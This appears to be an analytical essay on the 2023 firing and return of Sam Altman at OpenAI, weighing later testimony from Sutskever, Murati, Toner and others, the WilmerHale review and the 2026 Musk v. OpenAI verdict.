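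Sutskever seems to have realized late how large the revolt was. According to CTech, he testified that he deliberately stayed off the internet during the weekend after the vote and at first did not know about Microsoft's plans or the employees' revolt. But he knew from Friday's meeting that some staff were angry, and at some point he heard the executives tell the board that the company would not survive without Altman.

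The Wall Street Journal reported that week that Sutskever changed his mind after intense discussions with employees and a conversation at the office with Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, who cried and pleaded with him to reconsider. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding.

On Monday morning Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had never intended to harm OpenAI. He also signed the employee letter, which threatened resignations unless the board, including him, stepped down. His post did not retract anything in the Altman memo. He regretted his part in the removal and the damage it was doing, but he could still have believed that Altman had lied.

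Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he changed sides to save OpenAI, because otherwise "the company would be destroyed". He said he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Musk's lawyer suggested a financial motive, asking in the deposition whether Sutskever had worried on the Saturday about losing his equity in OpenAI. Sutskever said he had not, and his own lawyer stopped him from saying what he thought it was worth at the time. By the trial his stake was worth about $7 billion. Changing sides on Monday was the way to save both the company and his shares, so it doesn't show which mattered more to him. But he had held shares on Thursday too and still voted to remove Altman, and by Monday his estimate of what the staff would do had changed.

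At the trial, Sutskever also used the phrase "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* applies it to his call for Altman's reinstatement, while a summary of KQED's *OpenAI's "Hail Mary"* applies it to the firing. The Observer's version is more likely, though confirming it would require the trial transcript. It puts the phrase next to his statement that the company would otherwise be destroyed, which CTech also links to his reversal. Fortune likewise reported his testimony that he signed the letter to try to prevent OpenAI's destruction. The phrase also suits Monday, when he changed sides, better than Thursday, when he expected the staff to take the news calmly.

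Murati had been too optimistic about the effect of Sutskever's signature. The other three directors still had enough votes to carry on without him, and they held out until Tuesday.

### The terms of Altman's return

The agreement gave the employees most of what they had demanded. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, Taylor became its chairman, and Lawrence Summers joined it. Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman came back to the company, and the tender offer went ahead.

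The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, although the signatories had wanted every director out. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, which became the WilmerHale review. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, would therefore help oversee both him and the inquiry. Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's reinstatement, lost his seat, as did the two directors who had held out. On Wednesday he posted that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was (Fortune, 2023).

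Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible board members in case Altman returned. They vetoed at least two of them, and one later joined the board, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called Microsoft's input "suggestions", and Microsoft had no legal power to do more than suggest. But Microsoft was offering a job to every OpenAI employee during the negotiations, so the directors could not easily ignore its objections.

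## What they and others said later, 2024 to 2026

### The March 2024 report and the denials

In early March 2024, The New York Times reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had shared her concerns with the board. Until then, the firing had looked like the directors' own initiative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), the newspaper's sources said that Sutskever had also complained about Altman, and that the directors had feared losing such senior executives if Altman stayed.

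A lawyer for Sutskever denied that he had approached the board. Murati wrote to staff that the board had asked her for feedback, that she had told the directors what she had already told Altman, and that she had never supported their actions and had "fought the actions aggressively". She blamed the former directors for the story, which she called an attempt to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) cited this statement when she left.

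The sworn evidence contradicts the denial made on Sutskever's behalf. Toner testified that Sutskever had reached out first. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was already discussing Altman with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sutskever had told a fellow director that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button".

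Murati's denial is better supported, but she left a lot out. Her texts from the weekend after the firing show that she tried to bring Altman back, and her list from September 2022 shows that she had taken some of her complaints to him first. She didn't mention the material she had given Sutskever, which included screenshots of texts between Altman and Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had shown her the finished Altman memo, he thought it "possible and likely", though he had no definite memory of doing so. If he did, she knew before the firing how he was using her material.

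### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024. A special committee of the new board had hired the law firm three months earlier. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. Sutskever testified that they interviewed him.

WilmerHale found that the old board had fired Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, "without a full inquiry" and without letting him respond. It also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

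WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted "within [their] broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because the bylaws required no cause, so the directors needed only to have decided that they could no longer rely on him. The firm confirmed that they had lost trust in Altman and that their announcement of 17 November had accurately given their reasons. OpenAI published no finding on whether they were right to distrust him.

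WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. This can be reconciled with McCauley's list of reasons, even though three of her six incidents involved safety reviews of GPT-4 models, because her complaint in those cases was about what Altman had said or failed to disclose. A director can object to being misinformed about a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous. Toner's public account that May was similar. Fortune (2024) reported that she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board, and that she blamed Altman for years of "withholding information".

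OODA Loop (2024) quoted Bret Taylor as telling reporters that the review had concluded the old directors "acted in good faith", which is not in the published summary. He also said that trust had broken down with Brockman as well as Altman, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. That fits with Sutskever's separate memo about Brockman.

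OpenAI never published a full report, and accounts differ on whether WilmerHale delivered one. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted their report that day. OpenAI described only several briefings for the special committee and a summary of findings, which the committee released. The public therefore has to rely on a summary from people who had just expressed full confidence in Altman.

Altman also had a say in who would investigate him. During the crisis he texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive, and then "bret handles the investigation". The final arrangement was very close to this proposal. The New Yorker published the message in 2026. McCauley testified that when Taylor was considered for a board seat earlier, she had worried about his deference to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence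 of Taylor or Summers, but had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge it.

This makes the findings that favour the old board more persuasive, because the committee had little reason to volunteer them, but it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Altman rejoined the board as soon as the review ended, and three new directors joined with him. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Sutskever had no such hotline in 2023, when he sent his evidence by disappearing email.

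### Two departures

Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati announced her departure in September and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, observed that only Altman remained of the four leaders in a March 2023 photograph. Brockman, however, was on leave and later came back.

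### Sutskever on the process and on Altman

In his deposition of 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the process that led to the removal was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He repeated both criticisms at the trial on 11 May 2026 and added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He may have meant advice about the announcement. The New Yorker reported that the board had followed legal advice when it said only that Altman was not consistently candid.

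Inexperience only partly explains the haste. According to The Decoder, the four directors agreed that they had to act quickly and surprise Altman, because he would do everything he could to prevent his removal if he heard of it. Sutskever had given much the same reason for not sending Altman the memo. So at least some of the rush was deliberate, and Sutskever had helped to cause it.

Sutskever also shared responsibility for the lack of an inquiry. His memo suggested that the directors speak to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he did not know whether anyone had done so and that he had never discussed it with the other directors. He had not questioned Diane Yoon either, although she had sat in on the meetings between Altman and Murati that he described as retaliation. When the lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It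 didn't occur to me."

But Sutskever did not take back his opinion of Altman. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he said no. At the trial he said he had supported the firing because an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" was not "conducive to reach any grand goal".

Sutskever suggested that a replacement might have been little better. He expected that, with very few exceptions, whoever ended up in charge of AGI would be skilled at using power, and he compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians". This is less hopeful than one would expect from someone who had wanted Altman dismissed, but he said it two years later, and nobody had asked him to compare Altman with Murati.

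### Murati's later defence

Murati has defended her complaints more openly since leaving OpenAI. She told The New Yorker in April 2026 that the board had sought feedback and that she had described what she was seeing. "Everything I shared was accurate, and I stand behind all of it," she said. In her testimony she still described the complaints as concerns about management, and she has not said that Altman deserved to be fired.

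Her claim of accuracy is hardest to accept for the Y Combinator story, which she had only at second hand, though later reporting has made that story more plausible. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that Paul Graham had privately told colleagues that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. Graham once said, "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Farrow and Marantz drew on documents from the period and interviews with several of the firm's founders and partners. Graham has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman, and he told the magazine that he and his colleagues had no legal power to fire anyone. Altman has also said in depositions that Y Combinator did not fire him.

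### Altman's account

Altman testified that the directors would not elaborate on their charge that he had lacked candour. Nadella supported this account, saying that he "never got clarity" about the charge.

Altman was describing the Friday call, though, and he heard more over the following days. Farrow and Marantz reported that in a later call the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters that he did not recall the exchange but might have meant that he tried to be a unifying force. He blamed some of the criticism on having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career.

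This is close to Murati's testimony that Altman told people what they wanted to hear, though the accounts differ over what to call it. An executive who avoids conflict may tell two colleagues different things to avoid disappointing either, and then neither can rely on him. Sutskever called this lying. The directors needed to settle whether Altman meant to deceive anyone before accusing him of dishonesty in public, but not before concluding that they couldn't supervise him.

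Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" and had taken no part in approving a deal with Reddit, in which he owns shares. Taylor joined the board after the firing, so his testimony is evidence about Altman's conduct since then, but offers little evidence about how Altman treated the directors in 2023.

### What the witnesses had at stake

Sutskever had reasons to help OpenAI, because he held a $7 billion stake in it and believed it was probably paying his lawyers. Musk wanted the court to unwind the company's for-profit structure, which could have cost Sutskever a great deal. Sutskever's testimony is therefore most believable where it hurt OpenAI, as his criticism of Altman did. His statement that Musk never negotiated special promises when funding the nonprofit deserves more caution, because it served Sutskever's financial interests.

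Sutskever also had reasons to want Altman to look bad. His company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyer told the court that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing. But he wrote the memo in 2023, before he had a rival company, so competition can't explain why he first held these views.

Murati's interests changed between her statements. In March 2024 she worked for Altman and had good reason to play down her part in his removal. By 2026 she ran a competitor and was free to say that her complaints were accurate. Her 2022 list is useful because she wrote it before either pressure existed.

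Altman and the former directors were defending their own conduct, and Altman also needed the jury to believe him about OpenAI's early promises to Musk. Musk's lawyers used the firing to argue that even Altman's own board had not trusted him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said in her closing argument that every other important witness corroborated Altman. Even if that is true of OpenAI's founding, it doesn't fit the evidence about 2023, since Murati, Sutskever and Toner all testified that he had not been honest with people.

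### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They answered only the questions about the deadline on the verdict form, so they did not have to decide whom to believe (The Decoder, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately.

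So no court has ruled on whether the memo was true or whether Altman deceived the board. A decision on the merits might not have settled those questions, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. His lawyers brought up the firing mainly to damage Altman's credibility.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the judge, "Our intention is to appeal", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Musk announced that he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the deadline depended on a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Winning on that point would revive Musk's claims, but the appeals court would still not need to examine the memo. *Following OpenAI win over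 Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that both sides also turned to a possible second phase of the trial, on Musk's antitrust claims. Those claims are even further removed from the firing.

### Could the board have made the firing last?

Farrow and Marantz come closest to arguing that the board never had real power against investors and staff, writing that it was "backed into a corner". They reported that within hours of the firing, Thrive Capital paused its investment and suggested that the deal, and the employees' payouts, would go ahead only if Altman returned. Colleagues phoned and messaged people who hesitated to sign the employee letter. Toner described the choice as either "Control Z", the keyboard shortcut for undo, or watching the company fall apart.

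Investors had this leverage before the directors voted, but it depended on the staff. Microsoft's job offers threatened OpenAI only if employees were prepared to accept them, and on Friday afternoon nobody knew how many would. The directors then gave employees almost no reason to side with the board. Toner has also called the board's move a success because Altman was "on notice", according to The Decoder. That argument was more convincing when he had just lost his board seat and agreed to an investigation. He got the seat back less than four months later, and since October 2025 the rules have made him harder to dismiss.

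Nadella testified that the firing was "amateur city", which implies that better directors could have done it properly. WilmerHale and Sutskever also indicated that the board had rushed, and the board hurt its position further by staying silent. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who sat on Microsoft's board, told The New Yorker that he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing". Chris Lehane, who was advising Altman, blamed a coup by effective altruists, a movement whose members try to do the most good and often worry about AI. The directors offered little to counter his account.

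The directors did have a reason for secrecy. Altman had already tried to get two of them off the board, and warning Microsoft would have meant trusting Nadella not to tell Altman. Nadella's conduct over the weekend suggests this would have been risky, since he and Altman were drafting public statements together by text. Nadella also had an interest in saying that the board should have consulted him, because Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was a defendant in the case. But the need for secrecy ended when the directors told Altman he was fired, so it can't justify their failure to explain themselves to the staff that afternoon.

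Toner puts more of the blame on insiders, and above all on Murati's silence. Much of the directors' evidence about Altman's management came from Murati, so they could hardly describe it without exposing her, but she was free to come forward.

Murati responds that she had given feedback but never agreed to a firing. The staff's response to Sutskever on Friday also counts against Toner's argument. If the plan depended on Murati's public support, the directors needed to ask for it before they signed the papers, but according to Brockman she learned of the decision only that night.
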